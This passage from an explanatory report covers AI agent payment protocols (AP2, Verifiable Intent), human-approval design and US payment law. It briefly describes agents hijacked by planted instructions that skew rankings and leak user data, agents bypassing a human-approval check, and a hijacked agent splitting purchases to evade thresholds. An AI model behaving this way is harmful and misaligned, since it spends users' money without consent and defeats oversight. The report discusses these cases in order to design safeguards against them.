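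Either type can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises one specific purchase, while an open mandate sets conditions for a future one. If the user is present, they approve the final basket and sign closed mandates. If they will be away, they sign open mandates in advance, and the agent later writes the closed ones and signs them with its own key. The open mandate contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the agent's private key.

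AP2 lets either the user's wallet or the company behind the agent sign a mandate. The wallet signs with a digital credential that an outside issuer gives the user. The company shows the user the terms and then signs with its own key, which it must keep out of the agent's reach because otherwise the agent could authorize its own purchases. A merchant that accepts a mandate signed by the company is relying on the company's word that the agent can't reach the key and that the user consented.

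After checking a mandate, the merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt that records whether they accepted or rejected it. The Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), a shopping standard that works with AP2, also requires an order to fail if the two sides have agreed to use mandates and the agent then tries to complete it without them. This rule is in the January 2026 text, which predates AP2 version 0.2.

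### The ten constraints

An open mandate expresses the user's conditions as constraints. AP2 defines two for checkout mandates and eight for payment mandates.

| Constraint | Mandate | What the checking program looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Checkout | The seller is on the list |
| Line items | Checkout | The basket holds the required number of acceptable items and nothing else |
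| Allowed payees | Payment | The recipient of the money is on the list |
| Allowed payment instruments | Payment | The card or account is on the list |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | Payment | The company that starts the payment for the user is on the list |
| Amount range | Payment | This payment is between a minimum and a maximum, in the stated currency |
| Budget | Payment | This payment and all earlier ones together stay within a total |
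| Agent recurrence | Payment | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the agent hasn't made too many |
| Execution date | Payment | The payment date falls within a stated period |
| Reference | Payment | The payment belongs to a purchase made under a particular open checkout mandate |

Most of these constraints resemble the limits that a wallet or scoped key can already impose. The line-items constraint adds the most, because it lets a seller compare the basket with what the user allowed, by product number. In one of AP2's examples, the user accepts either red or blue shoes plus one type of sock, so a basket fails if it has both pairs of shoes or no socks.

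Developers can define more constraints if they specify each constraint's name, its fields and how to evaluate it. A program has to treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed.

The amount range is in cents, so a cap of $200 is written as 20000, although one example in the documentation is 100.50. The budget example is 1000.00, apparently in whole dollars. A developer who entered a $1,000 budget in cents, as 100000, could accidentally authorise $100,000.

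### Two concert tickets for at most $1,000

In an example from AP2's documentation, a user wants an agent to buy two concert tickets while the user is away, as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The example is one sentence long, so the details below are one way of filling it in. Suppose a seller offers tickets by section, and Sections A and B are nearest the stage.

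1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows only this seller and exactly two tickets, from Section A or B. The payment mandate sets a maximum of 100,000 cents, allows only this seller and one of the user's cards, and refers to the checkout mandate by its hash. Both contain the agent's public key and expire the day after sales open.
2. The agent tells the user what it understands the task to be. The trusted surface displays the mandates, and the user approves them with, say, a face scan. The surface signs them, and the user goes to bed.
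3. When sales open, the agent puts two Section A tickets in the basket. The seller returns a signed checkout for $970, made up of two tickets at $470 and $30 in fees.
4. The agent writes the closed mandates and signs them. Both contain the hash of this checkout, and each is also tied to the open mandate it relies on.
5. The credential provider verifies the signatures and expiry times, and checks that the agent's key is the one in the open mandate. It then checks that $970 is within the limit and that the seller and card are on their lists. If everything passes, it issues a payment token.
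6. The seller verifies the checkout mandates in the same way and compares the hash with its latest version of the basket. It confirms that it is the allowed merchant and that the basket holds two acceptable tickets and nothing else.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout, and that the payment mandate refers to the same open checkout mandate that the seller saw. It takes the money, and the agent receives a receipt from each of them.

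The two mandates catch different mistakes. If the fees were $70, the total would be $1,010 and the purchase would fail at step 5. If the agent added a $25 T-shirt, the total of $995 would pass step 5, but the seller would refuse the basket at step 6.

The wish to be close to the stage is recorded only as a list of acceptable sections, which the agent draws up. If half of Section B is behind a lighting tower, tickets for those seats still pass every check. The constraints also don't require the two seats to be next to each other. The documentation is inconsistent about what happens when a seller gives each seat its own number. The matching procedure would accept two different seats from the list, but the description of the field requires exactly one of the listed items to be in the basket.

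The agent also must have the product numbers before the user signs, which may be impossible if the seller publishes them only when sales open. And if the seller allows only one ticket per order, the agent can't place two orders, because the line-items constraint doesn't support splitting a mandate across several checkouts.

### Using the same mandate twice

The $1,000 maximum applies to each payment. If the agent used the same open mandates for five orders of $970, it would spend $4,850, and every order would satisfy the amount range. AP2 therefore forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt.

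This rule is addressed to the shopping agent, which AP2 also treats as a possible attacker. Credential providers, networks and processors may refuse overlapping mandates, but the specification doesn't require them to. If a hijacked agent ignored the rule, there might therefore be no one responsible for stopping it.

The software around the model can provide some protection. AP2 suggests that ordinary code should inspect each closed mandate before signing it, and requires that receipts be protected from tampering by the model. If the code won't sign again until it has a rejection, a hijacked model can't obtain a second signature. One passage assigns the duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which would be the model, but this is presumably a slip because planted text can influence the model. The protection depends on the operator being honest and having written the code properly,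 which neither the seller nor the bank can easily check.

The user could shift some of the work to the credential provider by adding a recurrence constraint with a maximum of one payment, or a budget of $1,000. The credential provider must evaluate every constraint in a payment mandate, and these two can't be evaluated without a record of earlier payments. There are still two ways for this to go wrong:

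- The rule for counting recurrences doesn't make clear whether the count includes the payment under review. If it doesn't, a maximum of one allows two.
- If the mandate permits cards from two different providers, each provider may count only the payments that it handles. Naming a single card avoids this.

The ban on reuse can also hurt an honest agent. If the seller's server crashes during the rush for tickets and no receipt arrives, the agent has neither tickets nor a rejection. It isn't allowed to use the mandate elsewhere, and the concert may sell out while it waits.

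Requiring the credential provider to refuse a second use would be safer. The provider sees each request before it releases the means of payment, and it can cancel an unused token, which would also let the agent try again after a crash. In version 0.2, protection against double spending depends mostly on a promise by the company that runs the agent.

### What Verifiable Intent adds

Mastercard developed a closely related format with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), by Mastercard's chief digital officer, describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised, which merchants, card issuers and consumers can all consult. Mastercard planned to build the format into its Agent Pay service.

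Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft at version 0.1, arranges the signatures in three layers:

1. The credential provider signs a credential for the cardholder. It names a key on the cardholder's device and lasts about a year.
2. The device signs the mandate. If the user has approved a finished purchase, the mandate lasts about 15 minutes. If the agent is to act alone, it lasts between 24 hours and 30 days and names the agent's key.
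3. An agent acting alone signs the final purchase. This layer lasts about five minutes and has one part for the payment network and another for the merchant.

The purchase can be traced back through the cardholder's device to the card's provider. This is a stronger link than AP2's option of letting the agent's company sign on the user's behalf, although AP2 also permits a chain that starts with the user's own credential. Mastercard is also more specific about time limits than AP2, which recommends the shortest practical lifetime for an open mandate but gives no figure. The five-minute limit in the third layer protects less than it may appear to, because an agent can sign a new final purchase while the mandate behind it is still valid, and that mandate may last a month.

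Mastercard distinguishes conditions that a machine can enforce (amounts, payees and merchants) from descriptions that only provide context (a product's name, brand, colour and size). One of Fourez's examples is an agent that buys an item in the right size. Under the draft, a size restricts the purchase only if it has its own product number on the list of permitted items. Otherwise, the purchase of a size 6 can go through even if the mandate records that the user wanted a size 9.

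A mandate also doesn't show what has happened since the user signed it. *Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), a proposed extension to Mastercard's format, gives the example of an agent with a valid mandate to buy shares on an exchange that has halted trading. The proposal would let a mandate require a fresh signed statement from an outsider, such as confirmation that the exchange is open or that the wallet holds enough money. If the statement is missing or unfavourable, the purchase stops. A similar check could stop an agent from buying concert tickets after the band has cancelled. The proposal is an individual draft without official standing. Programs that don't recognise the new constraints would have to reject any mandate that contains them.

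### What AP2 leaves to others

AP2 doesn't specify how the user's words become a mandate. The agent interprets the request and writes the text that the user then approves. According to AP2's FAQ, the protocol addresses the risk of an agent "hallucinating" a purchase by requiring signed proof of what the user intended. But the same agent may have misunderstood the request when it wrote the mandate. Suppose a user asks for concert tickets on "the second Friday in July" and the agent enters the wrong date. If the user signs without noticing, the later checks will block tickets for the date the user meant and allow tickets for the wrong one.

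Having the agent repeat the task back to the user is a sensible defence, and it probably works for an order of two tickets. It works less well when the terms are codes, because a user who recognises a date may not know whether Section B is a good place to stand.

The specification also doesn't cover delegation between agents, although its designers consider it possible in principle. An open mandate contains one agent's key, so a travel agent can't simply pass the mandate to a helper agent that books flights. The travel agent could sign the purchase for the helper, but the airline would then have no indication that the helper had chosen the flight, or that the travel agent had approved it without checking.

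The third omission is a procedure for disputes. AP2 specifies how to verify that the mandates and receipts in a dispute belong together and that nobody has altered them, so that they can serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. It doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records, how an investigator obtains them or how to decide the case. Mastercard also excludes dispute resolution from its draft, although Fourez says that the record will help to resolve disputes quickly and fairly. The record should help when a user denies having authorised a purchase, but it helps much less when everyone agrees that the user signed and they disagree about whether the agent chose well.

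### Authorised, delivered and wrong

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives the clearest example of that second argument. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, imagines a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags.

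The agent had authority to make each payment, and each merchant delivered what the agent ordered, but the family got a holiday it didn't ask for. In Wagman's words, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge", and payment systems can verify only the first. She argues that a signature can't prove that the agent understood the family's preferences or acted in the family's interest.

Whether the family authorised flights for the wrong weekend depends on what counts as the authorisation. They had told the agent a different weekend, so the flights were unauthorised if everything they said counts. But if only the signed mandate counts, and it contained a budget and a list of airlines but no travel dates, the flights were authorised. Merchants and banks weren't present for the conversation, so they can only check a purchase against the mandate, and can all approve one that breaks the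 principal's instructions.

The hotel is a harder case. The family may never have mentioned the distance to the beach. If so, the agent broke no instruction under either meaning, but it made a choice that a competent human travel agent would probably have avoided.

Wagman also worries about whose interests the agent serves. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases through its wallet at launch, but she expects business models to change. If a hotel chain paid for a better position in the agent's results, the agent might pick the distant hotel for that reason. The mandate would be just as valid, and the family could not tell a paid preference from an honest mistake. She proposes enforceable standards of loyalty and disclosure of paid influence, and rules on who bears the loss.

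### How well agents have chosen in experiments

The family trip is invented, but agents have made similar mistakes in experiments. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The best models came close to ideal purchases when the search results were good, but did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly tended to accept the first proposal it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. A customer who lost out this way would have found nothing wrong with the payment, since the agent had bought an acceptable product within its budget.

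In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had AI agents buy and sell second-hand goods for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals. When Anthropic compared two of its models, people with the stronger model got better prices, but those with the weaker one didn't seem to notice they were doing worse. A safeguard that relies on the principal to complain could therefore miss this kind of loss.

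Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, have also let agents run small shops. In *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model spent about a month running one in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it didn't accept. It also sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them. In a second phase, newer models with better tools largely stopped the shop from losing money. Making the agent look up prices and delivery times before quoting a customer was one of the more effective changes. But a similar shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom finished more than $1,000 in the red after journalists talked the agent into giving away its stock.

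*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a shopping agent built on AP2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Planted instructions changed how the agent ranked products and got it to reveal the user's private data. The test predates AP2 version 0.2, but the new version isn't presented as making the model immune to planted instructions. AP2 relies on the constraints to limit the damage when an agent picks a bad or malicious product.

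Most of these experiments used models that their makers have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to how often a current agent would make the same mistakes. They also did not measure how often an honest agent with a signed mandate buys the wrong thing. They are better evidence about which mistakes a program could catch. A rule against selling below cost would have saved Anthropic's shop some money on the cubes, but no rule that simple identifies the better offer that a customer's agent did not wait for.

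### Richer conditions, and asking the user again

One reply to Wagman is that the family's mandate was too thin. She partly agrees, since she wants mandates to record the user's priorities, the trade-offs the user would accept, and conditions that require the agent to ask. AP2 lets developers add constraints, and it also lets a merchant bring the user back to confirm a purchase. Between them, these could have prevented some of what went wrong with the trip:

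- The wrong weekend. A constraint on travel dates would have stopped the flights, provided the mandate had the right dates. (AP2's existing date constraint doesn't help, because it concerns the day of payment.) If the agent had misunderstood the dates from the start, the wrong flights would have passed.
- The non-refundable fare. An airline could label each fare as refundable or not, and a program could compare the label with the mandate. Somebody would have to decide how to label a fare that is refundable minus a $200 fee.
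- The missing bags. If the mandate required two checked bags, the airline's counteroffer would have failed. If nobody had thought to mention bags, there would have been no condition for it to fail.
- The distant hotel. A constraint could set a maximum travel time to the beach, but hotels tend to be optimistic about this, so the figure should come from somebody else. It would also need to specify whether the family is walking or driving.

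A careful family could thus have avoided perhaps three of the four faults. But each new constraint works only with merchants whose software can evaluate it. Unknown constraints count as failed, so most airlines might reject mandates from the first families to ask for refundable fares this way, or send the mandates back for confirmation.

Richer constraints also do little to prevent purchases that don't fit together. Suppose the family can travel in either of two weeks in July, and the mandates allow both. The agent books flights for the first week and a hotel for the second. The airline and the hotel each check their own booking and accept it. The credential provider sees both payments, and a budget constraint can keep their total below $5,000, but the provider doesn't normally see what is in the baskets. In AP2, only the agent's own software is in a position to compare the dates, which it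 could do before signing if its developer had thought of it.

Letting merchants require confirmation works best when they can see that a request is vague. AP2's example is a request that doesn't name a specific product. If the concert seller had replaced Sections A and B with a single "Front Floor", it could return an error so that the user could look at the actual tickets and approve them. Fourez likewise expects merchants to judge whether a more autonomous purchase needs further confirmation.

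The airline in Wagman's example would have had no such doubts, because it had received a precise order for seats it could supply and never saw the conversation containing the family's real plans. It also had a commercial reason not to ask, since asking gives the customer a chance to change their mind, and its own agent had just negotiated the bags away. Merchants who fear a later dispute have a reason to ask, but a weaker one if they hold a signed mandate that appears to authorise the sale.

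The family would do better to decide for itself when a purchase needs its confirmation, instead of leaving that to the merchant. Wagman's example of such an instruction is "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". A program can follow it by checking whether a fare is labelled nonrefundable, without predicting which fare will turn out best, and the family can then decide before the money becomes hard to recover. The instruction would have saved the holiday only if somebody had noticed, when the request for approval arrived, that the flights were for the wrong weekend.

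## Human approval: when a person must say yes

Human approval means a person allows a particular payment before the agent makes it. The family's rule about nonrefundable bookings would have required approval for the flights, but not for a hotel booking that could be cancelled. Under other arrangements, the agent asks for approval of every payment, or only of the task as a whole, and in some it can proceed if the person doesn't reply.

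### Four forms of approval

| Form | What the person decides | If the person doesn't respond | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each payment | Whether this purchase goes ahead | The agent doesn't pay | ChatGPT Wallet at launch |
| Above a threshold | Whether a large or unusual purchase goes ahead | Small payments continue and large ones wait | An invoice agent that must ask above $5,000 |
| Veto period | Whether to stop a payment the agent has announced | The agent pays | A supplier payment that a treasurer can cancel until 5 p.m. |
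| Task in advance | What the agent may buy later | The task doesn't start | A Cashfree permission to pay one electricity bill |

Only the first two are human approval in the strict sense. AP2 uses the first when the user is present, by having them sign the final basket. A person who approves a task in advance hasn't seen the purchase, and one who lets a veto period run out may not have seen anything.

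A veto period works when the payment can wait and the person who can object will see the notice in time. Suppose an agent announces a payment at 8 p.m. on Friday and gives the treasurer 24 hours to object. The money leaves on Saturday evening, 36 hours before anyone is back in the office. Counting only working hours would prevent this, but it could also make an urgent payment late. A veto period also doesn't suit purchases such as five-cent data requests, because the seller won't hold each one for a day.

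Some products fall between these forms. Fortune (2026) describes PayBox, a shopping wallet from MoonPay that works with Claude and ChatGPT. Users can limit it to purchases under $100 or have it notify them before any purchase. A notification lets the user veto a purchase only if they have time and a way to cancel it.

### ChatGPT Wallet and Walmart's Agent Profiles

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026) says the wallet requires a security check for every purchase. At launch, it is available only through dots, OpenAI's personal agents, to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, when the agent is ready to pay, the user sees the merchant, items, total and chosen card. The user then confirms with a check such as a face scan or fingerprint.

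The Paypers reports that the card network issues the payment token only after the user approves. This order is good because until then, the agent has no card number from the wallet to misuse, even if it follows instructions on a malicious web page.

OpenAI also cautions that approving a payment doesn't necessarily mean the agent has placed the order, so users should look for the shop's confirmation. A user who sees no confirmation and approves a second attempt could buy two pairs of headphones.

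Walmart announced Agent Profiles on 21 October 2026 in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*. Customers register each AI assistant as a separate profile in their Walmart account. They can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy alone up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. CNA's article of the same title adds that Walmart planned to introduce the profiles in November and that customers would be able to revoke an agent's access at any time.

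With the first setting, Agent Profiles work like ChatGPT Wallet. The second setting is harder to classify, because neither news report makes clear whether the $100 limit applies to each order, each month or the life of the profile. The reports also leave unclear whether a $120 order fails or goes to the customer for approval. The limit is an approval threshold if the order goes to the customer, and a cap the customer has approved in advance if the order fails.

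Walmart compares the arrangement to adding an authorised user to a credit card. The comparison fits the second setting but may not be very reassuring, since people who add a relative to their card often don't look at the purchases until the statement arrives. The limit also applies only at Walmart, so a customer whose agent shops at five retailers would have to set five limits, and no retailer could add up the spending across all of them.

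### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing a purchase takes somebody's time, so a principal who wants to review only some purchases needs a way to choose them. Let V be the price of a purchase, c the cost of one review, p the probability that the purchase is wrong, and q the share of wrong purchases that the reviewer catches. A review prevents an average loss of V × p × q, so it pays for itself when

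$$V > \frac{c}{p \times q}$$

Suppose a review costs $2, which is three minutes' pay at $40 an hour. If one purchase in 100 is wrong and the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, a review saves more than it costs only when the purchase is above $2 / (0.01 × 0.5), or $400. Reviewing a $20 purchase would cost $2 to prevent an average loss of 10 cents. Reviewing a five-cent data request would cost 40 times as much as the data.

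The $400 depends on several assumptions besides the three numbers:

- A wrong purchase loses its full price. If the shop takes the goods back for a 20% fee, only a fifth of the price is at stake and the threshold rises to $2,000. The loss can also exceed the first payment. For a $90 subscription with a minimum term of 12 months, V should be $1,080.
- Every purchase is equally likely to be wrong. A first payment to a stranger is probably riskier than a tenth order of printer paper. If 10% of first payments are wrong, they are worth reviewing from $40 upwards.
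- The reviewer never blocks a good purchase. Suppose the reviewer refuses 2% of the good ones, and each refusal costs $20 because a cheap fare has gone. This adds about 40 cents to the average cost of a review and raises the threshold to about $480.
- The principal cares only about average losses. Somebody who can't afford to lose $300 should review a $300 purchase anyway.

A single dollar threshold is therefore rather crude. A better rule would require approval for small purchases when the payee is new or the money is hard to recover, and allow larger ones without approval when the agent has bought the same thing many times and the shop accepts returns.

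### Careless approval

Principals are most likely to overestimate q, the share of wrong purchases that the reviewer catches. A user who has approved 99 sensible purchases has little reason to read the hundredth closely. If the reviewer catches only 10% of wrong purchases and still takes three minutes, the price threshold for worthwhile review rises from $400 to $2,000. If the reviewer catches none, no purchase is expensive enough to justify review.

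The formula only shows whether a review is better than no review, which is a low standard for a safeguard. This can mislead in practice, because careless reviewers also take less time. Suppose a user glances at the screen for a few seconds, which costs 5 cents, and catches 2% of wrong purchases. The threshold is then only $250, lower than for the careful review. But on a $1,000 purchase, the glance prevents an average loss of 20 cents, while the careful review prevents $5. After subtracting the cost of the reviewer's time, the glance gains 15 cents and the careful review gains $3.

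q is hard to estimate from a company's approval figures. If 1% of purchases are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them and a reviewer who never reads the requests approves 100%. A high approval rate may mean that reviewers are careless or that the agent is good.

A better test would mix in deliberately wrong requests, such as a doubled price or the wrong shoe size, and have the wallet block the payment if the user approves one. Suppose users catch 25 out of 50. The best estimate of q is then 50%, but with so few requests the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. That would put the threshold between about $310 and $550.

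None of the experiments described so far measured q for payments, so the 50% in the example is a guess. In Anthropic's market for second-hand goods, some people got worse prices and didn't notice. The market didn't test approval, but this result suggests that reviewers may miss a poor bargain even if they would catch a wrong size.

A reviewer can catch only what the approval screen shows. If it shows the merchant, items and total, the reviewer can spot headphones priced at $13,900, but may miss that a fare is nonrefundable or no longer includes checked bags unless the item description includes those terms. The Paypers notes that each approval in ChatGPT Wallet creates a record of what the user authorised. A face scan is good evidence that the user was present, but it isn't good evidence that they read the screen.

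### Splitting a purchase

An agent can avoid an approval threshold, like a per-transaction cap, by splitting a purchase into smaller ones. If the threshold is $400, a hijacked agent can buy $1,200 of gift cards in four $300 orders without anyone's approval.

One remedy is to apply the $400 threshold to the agent's total spending since the last review. The first $300 order would go through, but the second would bring the total to $600, so the wallet would hold it for approval. The reviewer would see both orders and could refuse the second. The money spent on the first may be lost, but no more than $400 can leave the wallet between reviews.

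For an honest agent that makes $20 purchases, this means one review for every 20 purchases. That takes less work than 20 separate reviews, but the reviewer can prevent only the payment that is waiting. For the other 19, the reviewer can only complain to the shop or tighten the agent's limits. The running total also has to include every wallet and sub-agent, or the agent could avoid review by splitting a purchase between them.

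### Two invoices

Companies have long required approval for large payments and often want two people to approve the largest. *Provable Authority*, written by executives of ChainIT, applies the same practice to agents. Under its protocol, someone with independent authority must approve a payment if it involves a new payee, a changed destination for the money, a higher value or an irreversible payment method.

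The invoice agent described earlier may pay approved vendors within limits of $5,000 and $25,000. Suppose a known supplier bills the company $3,800. Ordinary software checks that the supplier is on the approved list, that its bank account hasn't changed and that the amount fits the agent's limits. It reserves the $3,800 so that another payment can't use the same allowance, then issues a credential that works once, for this payment only. The agent then pays the bill without any human involvement.

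If the same bill asked for payment into a new bank account, a person would have to approve it despite the modest amount. A fraudster who imitates a real supplier usually has to change the account, so this trigger could catch a false invoice that a dollar threshold would miss.

Now suppose a new supplier bills the company $50,000, and the company requires two approvers for a payment of that kind. The payment would go as follows:

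1. The agent prepares the payment but can't release it, because the payee is new and the amount is above its limits.
2. The software computes a digest, or hash, of the payer, payee, destination account, amount and other details.
3. Jane reviews these details and approves with a biometric check. Her approval applies only to this digest.
4. A second person with separate authority reviews and approves the same digest.
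5. The software checks that both approvals are valid and that the digest still matches the payment, then issues the single-use credential.

If somebody changes the supplier's bank account between steps 3 and 4, the digest changes and Jane's approval no longer counts. This closes a gap in ordinary approval systems, where a person may approve one set of details on a screen and the company may then send different ones. The digest doesn't show that the supplier did the work, so one of the approvers still has to find the order or call whoever received the service.

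A second approver adds less than the first. If each independently catches half of the errors, the first catches 50% and the second another 25%. Suppose a proper review of an invoice costs $50 and 1% of invoices are wrong. The second review pays for itself on invoices above $50 / (0.01 × 0.25), or $20,000, so it makes sense for the $50,000 invoice even before allowing for the extra risk of a new supplier.

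The approvers may not be independent, though. If both read a summary that the agent wrote, the same false statement can mislead both. Each may also assume that the other has checked the order, so in the worst case two approvers review it less thoroughly than one would alone.

### The approval channel

All these calculations assume that a person gives the approval, so the agent must not control the approval channel. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on a range of leading models often got past a human-approval check on a popular wallet platform. It concludes that approval has to go through a trusted device outside the agent's control.

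A face scan or fingerprint helps because an agent can't supply one itself. It can also form part of the strong customer authentication that European law requires for many electronic payments. But the scan must be tied to a particular purchase. If the agent could change the basket after the scan, or write the description the user sees, it could use a real approval to buy something the user didn't agree to. The wallet should therefore take the payee and amount from the payment itself, as Wang recommends for programs that sign payments.

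The approval threshold, like a budget, also has to be stored where the agent can't change it.

### Is it only a faster checkout?

Wagman thinks OpenAI's requirement that a person approve every purchase will not last, and shouldn't. She calls an agent with such a requirement "a faster checkout button, not an agent". She expects approval to move from the transaction to the instruction, so that people say in advance what they want and the agent decides what to buy.

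For agents that buy data, a small budget protects the principal better than a tired reviewer would, because nobody can approve thousands of five-cent payments. The same is probably true of a weekly grocery order, where the sums are modest and the shop will refund spoiled food.

Her own example of the family holiday is a weaker case for dropping approval. Finding flights and a hotel that suit everyone can take an evening, while approving two or three bookings takes a few minutes. An agent that searches and leaves approval to the family still saves them most of the work. On the earlier assumptions, a $2 review of $2,400 flights prevents an average loss of $12. It would also have given the family a chance to notice the wrong weekend.

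Wagman would still let users set conditions under which the agent has to ask, so she disagrees with defenders of approval mainly about which purchases should require it. OpenAI is moving in her direction, as it expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance within limits. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa expects people to approve most agents' purchases at first, because trust will come slowly.

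A period of requiring approval for every purchase can also provide evidence about when to stop. If a user carefully reviews 300 purchases and finds nothing wrong, the agent's error rate for that kind of purchase is probably below 1%, by the usual rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. If the user catches only half of the errors, that limit rises to 2%, and if the user approves everything by reflex, the record provides no evidence about the error rate.

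Even a careful record applies only to conditions like those in which the user collected it. Three hundred good purchases from familiar shops are weak evidence of how the agent will behave on a web page written to deceive it, and a new model may make different mistakes. A user who lets the agent order groceries without approval after such a record could reasonably still require approval for flights.

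## Authorised payments in law, and who bears a loss

If people approve purchases in advance, as Wagman expects, somebody may later have to decide whether a payment fell within the approval. Software can compare the payment with a signed rule, but courts and banks apply legal tests that lawmakers wrote mostly with employees, relatives and thieves in mind, and they can reach a different answer.

### Actual and apparent authority

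Agency law covers people who act for others. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group for retail banks, quotes the standard American definition. Under that definition, a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent can then bind the principal through actual or apparent authority.

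An agent has actual authority to do something if the principal's words and conduct give the agent good reason to believe that the principal wants it done. Apparent authority depends on what the principal led an outsider to believe. Suppose a restaurant owner introduces Sam to a wine merchant as the restaurant's buyer, but privately tells Sam never to spend more than $1,000. If Sam orders $1,500 of wine, Sam lacks actual authority but has apparent authority, because the merchant had no reason to suspect the limit. The owner therefore has to pay, and can then try to recover the loss from Sam. Sam couldn't have created apparent authority just by claiming to be the buyer, because the merchant's belief has to come from something the owner did.

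By analogy, the airline in the family trip example could rely on the signed mandate. The family's conversation with the agent would be relevant to a claim against the agent's supplier.

Agency law applies to AI agents only by analogy, because software can't be an agent in the legal sense. A legal agent must be able to hold rights and owe duties, and the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, reaches the same conclusion about AI agents with wallets. Because an AI agent can't be liable for a fraudulent payment it approves, the law has to attribute the payment to a person or company.

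### Contracts that no person read

Software can bind its user to a contract. Section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, provides that two "electronic agents" may form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. Every US state except New York has adopted the model law, according to the law firm Proskauer. The official comments explain that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. For example, if a company's computer orders goods whenever stock runs low, the order is the company's act.

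The drafters assumed that such a program could do only what its instructions allowed. They also foresaw that AI might let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

Section 10 of the Act protects people who make mistakes when dealing with someone else's machine. If a customer types 12 instead of 2 into a shop's ordering system, and the system offers no chance to correct the error, the customer may be able to cancel. The customer has to notify the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. If the customer's agent orders 12, the ordinary law of mistake applies instead, because the error wasn't made by an individual. A buyer of data is unlikely to be able to cancel under section 10 even after a human error, because access to information is, according to the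 comments, a benefit that the buyer can't give back.

Section 14 establishes only that a contract can exist. Whether the user's bank has to refund the payment depends on separate rules, which vary by payment type.

### Regulation E: giving an agent access to a bank account

Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts in the United States, including debit card payments. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority" and that brings the consumer no benefit (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). A consumer who reports such a transfer within two business days of discovering it loses at most $50. After that the cap rises to $500, and if the consumer does not report the transfer within 60 days of the bank statement, the cap does not cover transfers made after that deadline. The bank must prove that a disputed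 transfer was authorised.

However, a transfer isn't unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it an access device. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines this as "a card, code, or other means of access" to the account. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide by a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, describes the regulator's example of a consumer who lends a card to a relative or co-worker. If the borrower exceeds the consumer's instructions, the consumer is fully liable until the consumer tells the bank that the borrower's permission has ended.

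Suppose a consumer gives an agent a debit card number and tells it to spend no more than $150 on headphones, and it spends $1,390. If the agent counts as a borrower, the consumer bears the whole $1,390. If a thief had spent the same sum, prompt reporting would have limited the consumer's loss to $50. There are at least three ways to apply the definition to an agent:

- The agent is the consumer's tool, as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act suggests. The consumer then initiated the payment, so it can't be unauthorised.
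- The company that runs the agent initiated the payment. The consumer gave that company the card number, so the exception applies and the consumer is liable.
- The bank issued the agent a token of its own, which the consumer never held. The consumer could argue that nobody "furnished" the consumer's access device, so a payment above the agreed limit was unauthorised. The bank would presumably reply that requesting the token amounts to the same thing.

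Goodwin considers the dispute between user and bank largely settled in the bank's favour, whether the third party is human or AI. The Consumer Bankers Association treats the exception's application to agents as an open question. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, worries that banks may have to cover agents' errors, and points out that Regulation E also gives consumers rights over "incorrect" transfers. But a bank that sends the sum ordered to the payee named hasn't made an incorrect transfer in any ordinary sense. Goodwin is probably right about an honest agent that was given a card number, because the first two readings both leave the loss with the consumer. The argument about separate tokens is untested.

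The exception also affects revocation, because a consumer who switches off an agent in its app may not have notified the bank. The consumer should also notify the bank to regain Regulation E's protection against later payments.

Credit cards fall under a different rule, Regulation Z, which also caps the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50. It treats a payment as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, so an agent that exceeds a private spending limit may still make an authorised payment. However, cardholders can dispute charges for goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. Goodwin expects some customers who simply regret an agent's choice to claim one of these problems. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss.

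### Article 4A: what a business agrees with its bank

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers business transfers such as a wire to a supplier, but not card payments. Every US state has adopted it in much the same form. It lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, a method of checking that a payment order comes from the customer. The procedure might require a signature from a particular key, and also a telephone call for orders above $10,000.

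If a company disputes a transfer, the analysis runs roughly as follows:

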